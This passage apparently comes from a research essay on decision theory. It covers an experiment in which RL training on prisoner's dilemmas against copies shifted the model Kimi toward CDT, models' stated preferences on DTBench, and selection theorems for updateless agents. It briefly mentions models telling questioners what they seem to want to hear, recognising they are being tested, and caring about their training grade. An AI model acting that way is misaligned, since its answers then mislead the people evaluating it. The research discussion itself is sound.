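Rewarding the pair's joint result would reverse the effect. Two cooperators earn 2 points between them, a mixed pair earns 1 and two defectors earn 0. In the same group of 16, the grades become

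cooperator: (11 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 15 ≈ 1.73

defector: (12 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 0.8

The average is now 1.5, so cooperators get +0.23 and defectors −0.7. Each answer has to be graded on its own pair's joint result. If all 16 answers received the group's total, every grade would equal the average and Kimi would learn nothing. A reply under the study suggests that AI companies probably use team rewards when they train several agents to work together.

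### From a choice to a theory

After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked for its favourite decision theory, based on 1,000 samples. The researchers also used DTBench, a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues about Newcomb-like problems. It has 537 questions, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test capability by asking questions with correct answers, such as what EDT would recommend in a given case. Random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model itself recommends taking one box, and the scoring records whether each answer agrees with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.

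After training, 24 of Kimi's answers to the attitude questions had moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 had moved the other way. If moves in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this favourable to CDT would happen by chance about five times in a million. The net shift was about 32% of the answers that had originally agreed only with EDT. The change spread well beyond the game that Kimi had played, since only 3 of the 24 answers concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were about stag hunts (games in which cooperating pays only if others do too) and 3 were abstract.

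A likely reason is that the training reinforced arguments along with choices. At the first step, Kimi's reasoning went back and forth about the two vendors before concluding that identical instances would choose alike, so it held its price. By step 70, its reasoning still noted that the other vendor was a copy, but concluded that slashing the price was better whatever the copy did. Answers that reached defection by this reasoning had scored higher, so training made the reasoning more likely too. For the value-based learners in earlier sections, training could reinforce only acts. Another view, suggested by one commenter, is that training works like an update towards the kind of mind that would produce the rewarded answers, and that defecting in prisoner's dilemmas goes with accepting CDT.

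After training, Kimi's answers depended on how the question was worded. It called cooperation in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational in 18 of 20 samples, up from none before training. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it answered no every time, both before and after training. It seemed to reason its way to agreeing with most of LessWrong that cooperation is rational. When told in another question that LessWrong users strongly favour taking one box, Kimi chose CDT over EDT in 25% of samples, up from 12%. Training made Kimi more likely to use one line of argument, but did not give it a theory that it applied everywhere.

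The researchers chose a very simple environment and designed it to make the effect as easy as possible to observe. They think it very unlikely that a company would train a model on games so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary training with several agents may create similar pressure, and there may be far more of this training, but the pressure could be weaker and noisier. Other training might also easily override the effect. The researchers have no good estimate of the effect's size in practice, and their results come from one model.

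### Whether FDT would defect too

One commenter who generally prefers FDT thought it should probably recommend defecting in this set-up, and another agreed. If they are right, a model that followed FDT perfectly would have received the same rewards as one that followed CDT. Whether they are right depends on the payoffs and on what the model is trying to maximise.

They are wrong for the payoffs in the table. If every copy cooperates with probability *p*, each earns 2*p* − *p* = *p* on average, so the best shared policy is to always cooperate. Four of the 32 prompts stress that the copy's choice may differ from Kimi's and that neither choice affects the other. FDT's answer stays the same because both copies still have the same probability of cooperating.

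The commenters are partly right about the prompts in which defecting against a cooperator earns 10. Each copy then averages

*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)(10 − 1) = 9*p* − 8*p*²

This is highest, at 2.53 points, when *p* is 9/16 (about 56%). Always cooperating earns only 1. An FDT agent that could randomise would therefore defect about 44% of the time on half of the prompts. Rewarding the pair's joint result would lead to the same mixture, because cooperating and defecting earn equal joint grades when 9/16 of a large group cooperates.

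The objection is strongest if the model cares about the signal that training uses, which is its grade minus the group's average. These differences always add up to zero across the group, so copies that all cooperate gain no more than copies that all defect, and FDT has no reason to prefer cooperation. A copy that defects while others cooperate still scores above the average, so it has reason to defect to the extent that its choice is independent of theirs. But the prompts described only the points, not this grading, so a model would have had to guess that it was in training and to care about its grade.

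EDT does not always recommend cooperation either. With the basic payoffs, an EDT agent cooperates only if its estimate of the chance that its copy cooperates is more than 50 percentage points higher when it cooperates than when it defects. An agent that is sure it and its copy always act alike will cooperate. An agent that already knows its exact probability of cooperating learns nothing about its copy from its own act, so it will defect. An agent that starts by treating every probability of cooperating from 0 to 1 as equally likely will also defect, because its estimate for the copy is two thirds after cooperating and one third after defecting, which is too small a difference.

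Training therefore penalised a choice that EDT and FDT recommend only under some readings of the game. The main result still holds, because Kimi did come to endorse CDT more often. But Kimi's defections in these games could not show which theory it was using, and the change became clear only from its answers to the questions afterwards.

The researchers suggest a defence that comes close to UDT. They would train or instruct the model to pick the policy it would selfishly want every instance in the same context to follow, then carry it out. With the basic payoffs, the model would always cooperate, leaving no defections for training to reinforce. They say the defence could fail if defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points, because the best policy would then be to cooperate 75% of the time. In a group of 16 that followed this policy exactly, the 12 cooperators would score 0.47 each and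 the 4 defectors 3.2 each, so training would push the model towards always defecting. Giving the model an outside source of random numbers might help, since it would not have to learn to randomise inside its own reasoning.

### What current models say they prefer

Stronger models understand these problems well. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's capability questions correctly. The index, which measures how well models reason about matters that are hard to test, excludes DTBench's attitude questions.

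The Kimi researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for their favourite decision theory. Each model named FDT in all 100 of its samples, though Fable often added that it preferred LessWrong-style theories more generally. Before its training, Kimi also tended to favour FDT or UDT over EDT when it didn't choose CDT.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 compares several Claude models on DTBench. Models that did better on the capability questions agreed with EDT more often on the attitude questions. Agreement with EDT also rose when the same model used more computation to answer.

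A model that seems to favor EDT may actually favor FDT, because the two theories give the same answer to most of the questions. Anthropic found 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times. Anthropic had no expert judgements of what FDT recommends in these cases, so these counts rely on the model's own reading of the theory.

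One of the 12 was a problem called XOR Blackmail. A scandal would cost the agent $150 million. A perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. After getting the letter, EDT recommends paying because payment would be evidence that there is no scandal. CDT and FDT recommend refusing because paying can't make a scandal go away. Mythos 5 refused.

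In all 102 transcripts, FDT's answer matched EDT's or CDT's. It differs from both in Counterfactual Mugging, so DTBench would have to score paying Omega as agreeing with neither EDT nor CDT. One of DTBench's developers says they want to add updatelessness as a separate dimension, but it isn't currently a priority.

Some of the attitude questions also depend on more than decision theory. In an example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a programmer asks an assistant to check a machine learning program. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent closer to CDT than to EDT, and the question is whether it must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as agreeing with CDT. But a model could give that answer because of its views on an assistant's duties to users.

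### Text, reward or reasoning

Models could have learned these preferences from human writing, such as posts on LessWrong, where most users favour taking one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal poll in which the major models all took one box, lists this as a possible explanation. It also suggests that the arguments for one box may be easier to follow by reasoning in words.

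In the XOR Blackmail transcript, Mythos 5 identified the Yudkowsky and Soares paper that the problem came from and recalled its recommendation as the "expected answer". Models may also be tailoring their answers to what the questioner seems to want to hear. A commenter on the Kimi study pointed out that someone who brings up a theory as obscure as FDT is probably a fan of it. An answer that comes from memory, or from a guess about the questioner, is weak evidence of what the model would do when nobody has mentioned decision theory.

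Stronger models have moved away from CDT, and reward does not obviously explain the trend. Bell and colleagues' theorem and Alex Mallen's 2026 argument about reward-seeking models both suggest that reinforcement learning should favour CDT. One DTBench developer takes this mismatch to mean that companies have not yet done much of the relevant multi-agent training. They may also have used team rewards, which favour cooperation. The Kimi study shows that reward can change a model's stated theory, but this is not evidence that reward produced the theory the model started with.

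The best evidence that reasoning affects which decision theory models favour is that the same model agrees more with EDT when it reasons for longer. Its training text and past rewards are unchanged, so the extra reasoning must make a difference. However, longer reasoning also gives the model more time to recall what it has read and to recognise that it is being tested. Most likely, models learn the theories from text and use reasoning to apply them, while later rewards can change which arguments they accept.

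We can't tell from these results whether the models are updateless. To cooperate with a copy, an agent only has to treat the copy's choice as linked to its own. It has not observed anything that would make cooperating a sure loss, whereas an agent facing Omega after tails knows that paying only loses money. The Kimi study therefore tests CDT against EDT and other theories that can recommend cooperation, but not whether a model would act on a plan after learning that its own part only loses money.

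### An experiment on Counterfactual Mugging

A direct experiment would be to train a language model on Counterfactual Mugging and then test it on cases it had not seen. The experimenter can sample the model to estimate how likely it is to pay, so the predictor can be real. A commenter on the Kimi study made this point about Parfit's hitchhiker.

Under the grading used for Kimi, the model would learn to refuse to pay, as REINFORCE does. A second copy could learn to pay if the experimenter graded each choice by its value before the toss. Comparing the two trained copies with the original would show how much each kind of training changed the model's behaviour and stated views.

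But the second copy might just learn to hand over points whenever asked. So its training should include games in which refusing is the better policy, and the later tests should use new stories and new odds. The table shows how three kinds of agent would respond.

| Test case | Updating agent | Updateless agent | Agent with a habit of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, reliable predictor | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
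| Tails had a prior probability of 99.5% | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| The agent was equally likely to meet Omega or No-mega | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| A stranger asks for money, with no predictor | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Alice's card game, with a low card | Show it | Hide it | No clear prediction |

The card game is the hardest of these tests because nobody asks for a payment. If a model trained only on muggings hid its low cards, it would have learned something more general than to pay when asked. A model that showed its low cards but still paid in new versions of the mugging would have learned a narrower rule.

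The experimenter should also avoid estimating the chance of payment by running the model on the same prompt. Any instance that reads the prompt might then be one of those runs, so a CDT agent that cared about the total score could have a reason to pay. The experimenter could instead base the forecast on the model's internal activity or its answers to differently worded questions, and say so in the prompt. The forecast would have to be accurate enough to make paying worthwhile, and the experimenter would have to check that it stayed accurate as the model changed.

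Some of the model's choices should come up within longer tasks that don't mention Omega or decision theory, because Kimi recognised the games it was given even without the usual words. The experimenter should ask for the model's views separately, because it might give up its points while calling that irrational, or defend UDT and then keep them.

A first step would need no new training, because the Kimi researchers published where to find their trained version. Anyone with access could give that version and the original the same counterfactual muggings. EDT and CDT both refuse to pay, so a shift from EDT to CDT should not change how often the model pays. But the original Kimi leaned towards FDT and UDT, which both pay. If the trained version paid less often, learning to defect against copies would also have weakened whatever made the original willing to pay Omega.

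## What a selection argument can and cannot prove

An experiment on Kimi would show what one kind of training did to one model. Showing that selection favours updateless agents in general requires an argument that covers many learning processes. Researchers call such a result a *selection theorem*.

### Wentworth's programme

John Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed looking for results that show what kind of agent natural selection, machine learning or competition for profit will produce in a broad class of environments. He wants to know which parts such an agent has (goals, for example, or a model of the world), how these parts exchange information, and how its brain or program implements them. A typical theorem assumes some of these properties and derives the rest.

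The Kelly criterion is an existing example of a selection argument. Suppose gamblers make a long series of independent bets and can stake up to all their money each time. Those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth will almost certainly see it grow fastest in the long run. The theorem predicts who will end up with most of the money, but it gives no reason why anyone should care about logarithms. Long-run growth is also why selection favours cautious payers when a whole generation shares one coin flip.

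People often describe the better-known coherence theorems as proving that an agent will follow a *dominated* strategy unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* makes a strong claim of this kind, that anyone who violates the standard axioms would accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. A post called *there are no coherence theorems* replies that none of the theorems people usually cite proves any such thing. Wentworth defends the theorems but thinks the current versions assume too much to describe real people.

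Wentworth points out that even a sound coherence theorem would not be directly about selection. It would show that a better strategy exists, and we would expect that strategy to win if all else were equal. But the selection process might never produce it, or might not reward it.

In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that always pay end up $9,900 better off than agents that never pay, whichever way the coin lands, so never paying is dominated. Yet a value-based learner that settles on a policy will settle on never paying, because refusing saves it $100 on each occasion, whatever its policy.

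In Nesov's original problem, neither paying nor refusing dominates, since payers do better after heads and refusers do better after tails. An updating agent could still make itself lose money whichever way the coin lands. Suppose it spends $1 before the toss on a contract that commits it to paying Omega, then another $1 after tails to cancel the contract. Omega foresees the cancellation and pays nothing after heads, so the agent loses $1 after heads and $2 after tails. But an agent that foresaw its own change of mind would avoid this loss by not buying the contract, and it would still refuse to pay Omega.

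One result in the programme bears directly on decision theory. In a comment under Wentworth's post, Linda Linsefors pointed to a paper on Newcomblike environments that she wrote with Bell and others, and Wentworth agreed that it contained a selection theorem. The theorem applies when rewards depend on the agent's policy, and it predicts agents that refuse to pay Omega.

### What competence forces an agent to remember

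More recent theorems concern what goes on inside a successful agent. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers agents that bet on what will follow if they carry out a given series of actions. An agent's *regret* is the share of the best possible success rate that it fails to achieve. If an event is 80% likely, always betting on it succeeds 80% of the time. An agent that bets against it a tenth of the time succeeds 74% of the time, so its regret is 1 − 0.74/0.80, or 7.5%. In general,

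regret = *w* · 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*)

where *w* is the probability that the agent makes the worse bet and *m* is the distance between the event's probability and one half. An agent with low regret can't make many bad bets, except on events that are close to coin tosses. Suppose that its average regret is 1%, and that half its bets concern events that are at least 80% or at most 20% likely. It then makes the worse of these bets at most 2.7% of the time.

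The theorem about memory follows from the same formula. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but some event is 80% likely after one and 20% likely after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way, so its regret averages 37.5% over the two, whichever bet it makes. An agent with low regret must therefore have a memory that usually differs between such histories. Nayebi calls this memory "belief-like" because it retains the differences that matter for prediction.

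Earlier results needed stronger assumptions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) showed how to recover a model of the environment from an agent's choices, but only for agents that do well at every goal in a large family and observe the environment completely. Nayebi assumes only low average regret, and allows agents that choose at random or see only part of their surroundings. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies a related case, in which the agent must infer a hidden feature of its environment from experience.

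An agent with belief-like memory may still be updateless. Nayebi's theorems are about the information an agent keeps, while UDT is about the probabilities it uses to choose. An updateless agent also has to know what it has observed in order to look up what its policy prescribes. When Omega asks for $100, an updateless agent could correctly bet that it will get nothing in return and still pay. An agent that refused to pay would need the same memory to make that bet.

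The theorems could not separate the two kinds of agent anyway. In Nayebi's setup, the agent announces its bet in a report that doesn't affect what happens next, so its betting policy doesn't change the chance of any event, and there are no policy-dependent payoffs. The policy with the best prior value therefore makes whichever bet looks best after updating, as in Okasha's result.

Another of Nayebi's results does not rule out updateless agents. He shows that even a perfect model of where each action leads does not settle what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, an agent might know that each of two medicines cures half of all patients without knowing whether a patient whom one failed to cure would have recovered with the other. But to calculate that the policy of paying is worth $4,950, an agent needs only the probability of each side of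 the coin and the policy's result after each. It doesn't have to connect the two results on any single occasion.

### What a theorem for updatelessness would assume

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) observes that updatelessness is an issue only in models where agents choose policies and not just single acts. But choosing among policies is not enough to make an agent updateless, because an agent that compares them only after learning that the coin landed tails will value paying at −$100. Likewise, a selection process will favour agents that pay only if it compares policies by their results after both heads and tails. The table lists what a theorem would have to assume and what happens if each assumption fails.

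| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Policy-dependent payoffs occur during selection | Updating and updateless agents with the same prior and goals do equally well |
| The predictor examines the versions of the policy that selection compares | All versions receive the same reward after heads, so refusers do better |
| Selection credits each reward to the whole policy | A learner that credits single acts learns to refuse |
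| Coins vary across the cases that selection compares | If everyone's coin is the same one and it landed tails, refusers do better |
| The advantage of paying exceeds the cost of the disposition | Payers decline even though they profit from Omega |

Under these assumptions, Nayebi's method would give a simple theorem. If each mugging has its own coin, a policy of paying with probability *q* earns an average of 4,950*q* dollars per mugging. The best policy averages $4,950, so the regret, as a fraction of that amount, is 1 − *q*. An agent with average regret of 1% must therefore pay 99% of the time.

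But suppose we measured success only among agents that Omega had already asked for money. The best result would be to lose nothing, and an agent that paid with probability *q* would lose 100*q* dollars on average, so doing well by this measure would require refusing to pay. Both theorems would be valid, and we can't determine by mathematics alone which one applies to a given animal or program, because that depends on how the process that shaped it added up its successes.

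### How much pressure there would be

The last assumption in the table is the easiest to overlook because the stakes in Counterfactual Mugging look high. If muggings make up one episode in a million, a policy of paying gains an average of $4,950 per mugging but only about half a cent per episode overall.

Small costs could cancel this. Suppose the disposition also leads the agent to give $100 to impostors who would never pay anyone. If the agent meets an impostor more than once in about 20,000 episodes, it loses more to impostors than it gains from Omega. The disposition could therefore survive if there were up to about 49 impostors for each true mugging, but not if there were more.

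A learner would also have trouble detecting such a small gain. A payer earns more than a refuser only when Omega's coin lands heads, which happens once in two million episodes on average. After 7.8 million episodes, there is still a 2% chance that the coin has never landed heads. If the agent's other earnings vary with a standard deviation of $10 an episode, payers and refusers would each need about 41 million episodes before the gap between their averages was twice its standard error.

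A similar limit applies to evolution. If a creature's number of offspring is proportional to its earnings, and the average creature earns $100 an episode, then payers have an advantage of about 0.005%. In a population much smaller than ten thousand, chance would matter more than this advantage in deciding whether a gene for paying spread.

Advocates can answer that an updateless disposition is useful far more often than counterfactual muggings occur, because it would also help an agent deal with drivers in deserts, thieves, and opponents at cards. This could make the selection pressure much stronger, but only if a single disposition governs all these cases. If an agent can learn to pay drivers and refuse Omega, its success with drivers creates no pressure to keep paying Omega.

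### No-mega and the choice of environment

A theorem would also have to specify which predictors agents meet, because some might reward agents for being disposed to refuse Omega, as No-mega does in the comments on Nesov's post.

Payers do better only if No-megas make up less than about 33% of the predictors. The table gives the averages per encounter.

| Share of No-megas | Payers' average | Refusers' average |
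|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,950 | $0 |
| 0.1 | $4,455 | $1,000 |
| 0.2 | $3,960 | $2,000 |
| 0.5 | $2,475 | $5,000 |

No-megas weaken the selection for paying even when payers still do better. If agents meet a predictor in one episode in a million and a fifth of the predictors are No-megas, the gain from paying falls from half a cent per episode to about a fifth of a cent.

No-mega's reward depends on how the agent would treat Omega, so a disposition to pay affects the agent's earnings even in episodes where Omega never appears. Some commenters objected that once Omega has appeared, the agent knows which predictor it is facing and can ignore No-mega. An agent that updated on the predictor's identity, but not on the coin, would pay whenever Omega asked. In a world where half the predictors were No-megas, it would average $2,475 an encounter, less than agents that refused. An agent following UDT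 would refuse there, provided that its prior matched the true mix of predictors.

Another commenter suggested a third predictor, which gives $10,000 to anyone whom No-mega would leave with nothing. If it is as common as No-mega, the two cancel out and payers do better again. A philosopher with no experience of these predictors may assume such a balance when choosing a prior, but in a theorem about selection it would be a factual claim about which predictors the agents encountered. No-mega has ordinary counterparts. An employer who hires a cashier because she would never give money to a stranger with a strange story rewards her for a refusal she may never have to make.

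No theorem can therefore show that selection favours paying in every environment. At most it can show which mixtures of predictors would favour it.

### Agents that selection cannot tell apart

Suppose a training programme contains many drivers who rescue people in return for a promise to pay, but no counterfactual muggings. An updateless agent and an updating agent that hates breaking promises will both pay every driver and earn the same rewards, but only the updateless agent will pay the first time Omega asks.

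These agents fit the rewards equally well, and so would many others. If training leaves out just 20 situations, with two possible acts in each, then more than a million policies agree on everything in training and differ elsewhere. Nayebi accepts a similar limit, that his theorems don't show an agent must distinguish states when the difference never matters to the goals it is tested on. He proves that two agents with vanishing regret and no unnecessary memory must remember the same things, apart from differences in labelling, but this holds only for distinctions that matter in the tests they share.

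Including muggings in training would narrow the range of behaviour but wouldn't determine the reasons for it. An agent might pay from habit, or because it enjoys paying. An agent that can't tell that nobody is watching might pay to protect its reputation, just as anger that evolved in small groups could make people take revenge on strangers. Clifton makes a related point that dominance arguments show at most that we must be able to model an agent's behaviour as if it had a certain prior and utility function, and have no bearing on how it decides. Similarly, a proof that agents that pay outcompete those that refuse wouldn't show how the paying agents decide.

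Reasoning backwards from an agent to its past is just as hard. A reviewer of Wentworth's post proposed "artifact theorems", which would identify the objective that shaped a finished system. An agent that pays Omega might have been shaped by real muggings, by an overseer who scored payments by their value before the toss, or by many forum posts in favour of paying, and its payments alone would not show which.

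### Whether training would find the simple rule

The best reply to underdetermination is that training favors some of the policies that fit over others. UDT is a single rule that covers the problems involving drivers, blackmailers, card players and Omega, whereas an agent with a separate habit for each problem needs a longer list of rules. If training tends to find short, general rules, it might produce an updateless agent even if that agent never met Omega in training.

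In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth gives some reasons to expect general rules. Natural selection and gradient descent both move by small steps, so they can only find a good design if similar designs also work fairly well. Both also rely on limited samples, which favours designs that still work when the environment changes slightly. He also draws on an argument from *Risks From Learned Optimization* that building an agent that works out what to do is more efficient than storing every answer when the right choice varies a lot between cases and the agent can tell in advance which case it is in. Wentworth offers these ideas as guesses that someone might turn into theorems. He expects agents evolved on a large scale in complex environments to contain separate parts for planning and for modelling the world, but he has not proved it.

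Even if he is right, an agent that works out what to do need not be updateless. "Update on what you see, then choose the best act" is also a short rule. It fits ordinary problems, which are the majority, exactly as well as UDT does. UDT may need more machinery, because an updateless agent has to keep track of possibilities it has ruled out, while an updating agent can discard them. If a learner halves a rule's weight for every extra bit of description, a rule ten bits shorter than its rival starts out about a thousand times more likely. Defending the reply therefore requires estimating how complex each rule is for a real brain or network, not just how long it looks in English.

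Kimi's training suggests that rewarding a narrow set of choices can spread a general line of argument. But the grading favoured defection, so the argument that spread was for CDT. The result provides no evidence that training favours UDT when several rules fit the rewards equally well.

Researchers could test the reply by rewarding agents for whole policies in several kinds of policy-dependent problem, such as the hitchhiker and Alice's card game, while leaving out anything like a mugging. If the trained agents then paid at their first mugging, but stopped paying when tails was nearly certain or No-megas made up more than a third of the predictors, that would be evidence that they had learned a general rule. A comparison group would have to train on the same stories with payoffs that didn't depend on policies. If those agents also paid, the cause would probably be generosity or something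 they had read.

One successful run could be luck, so the researchers would need to repeat the training from different random starting points. If all of 20 runs produced agents that paid, they could be 95% confident that more than 86% of such runs would.

Evidence about how the agents reason would have to come from inside them. If researchers could find where a network represents the prize for heads, they could lower that value without changing the network's input. With a fair coin and a reliable Omega, an agent that was weighing both outcomes of the coin flip should stop paying once the prize fell below $100, while one that paid from habit would continue.
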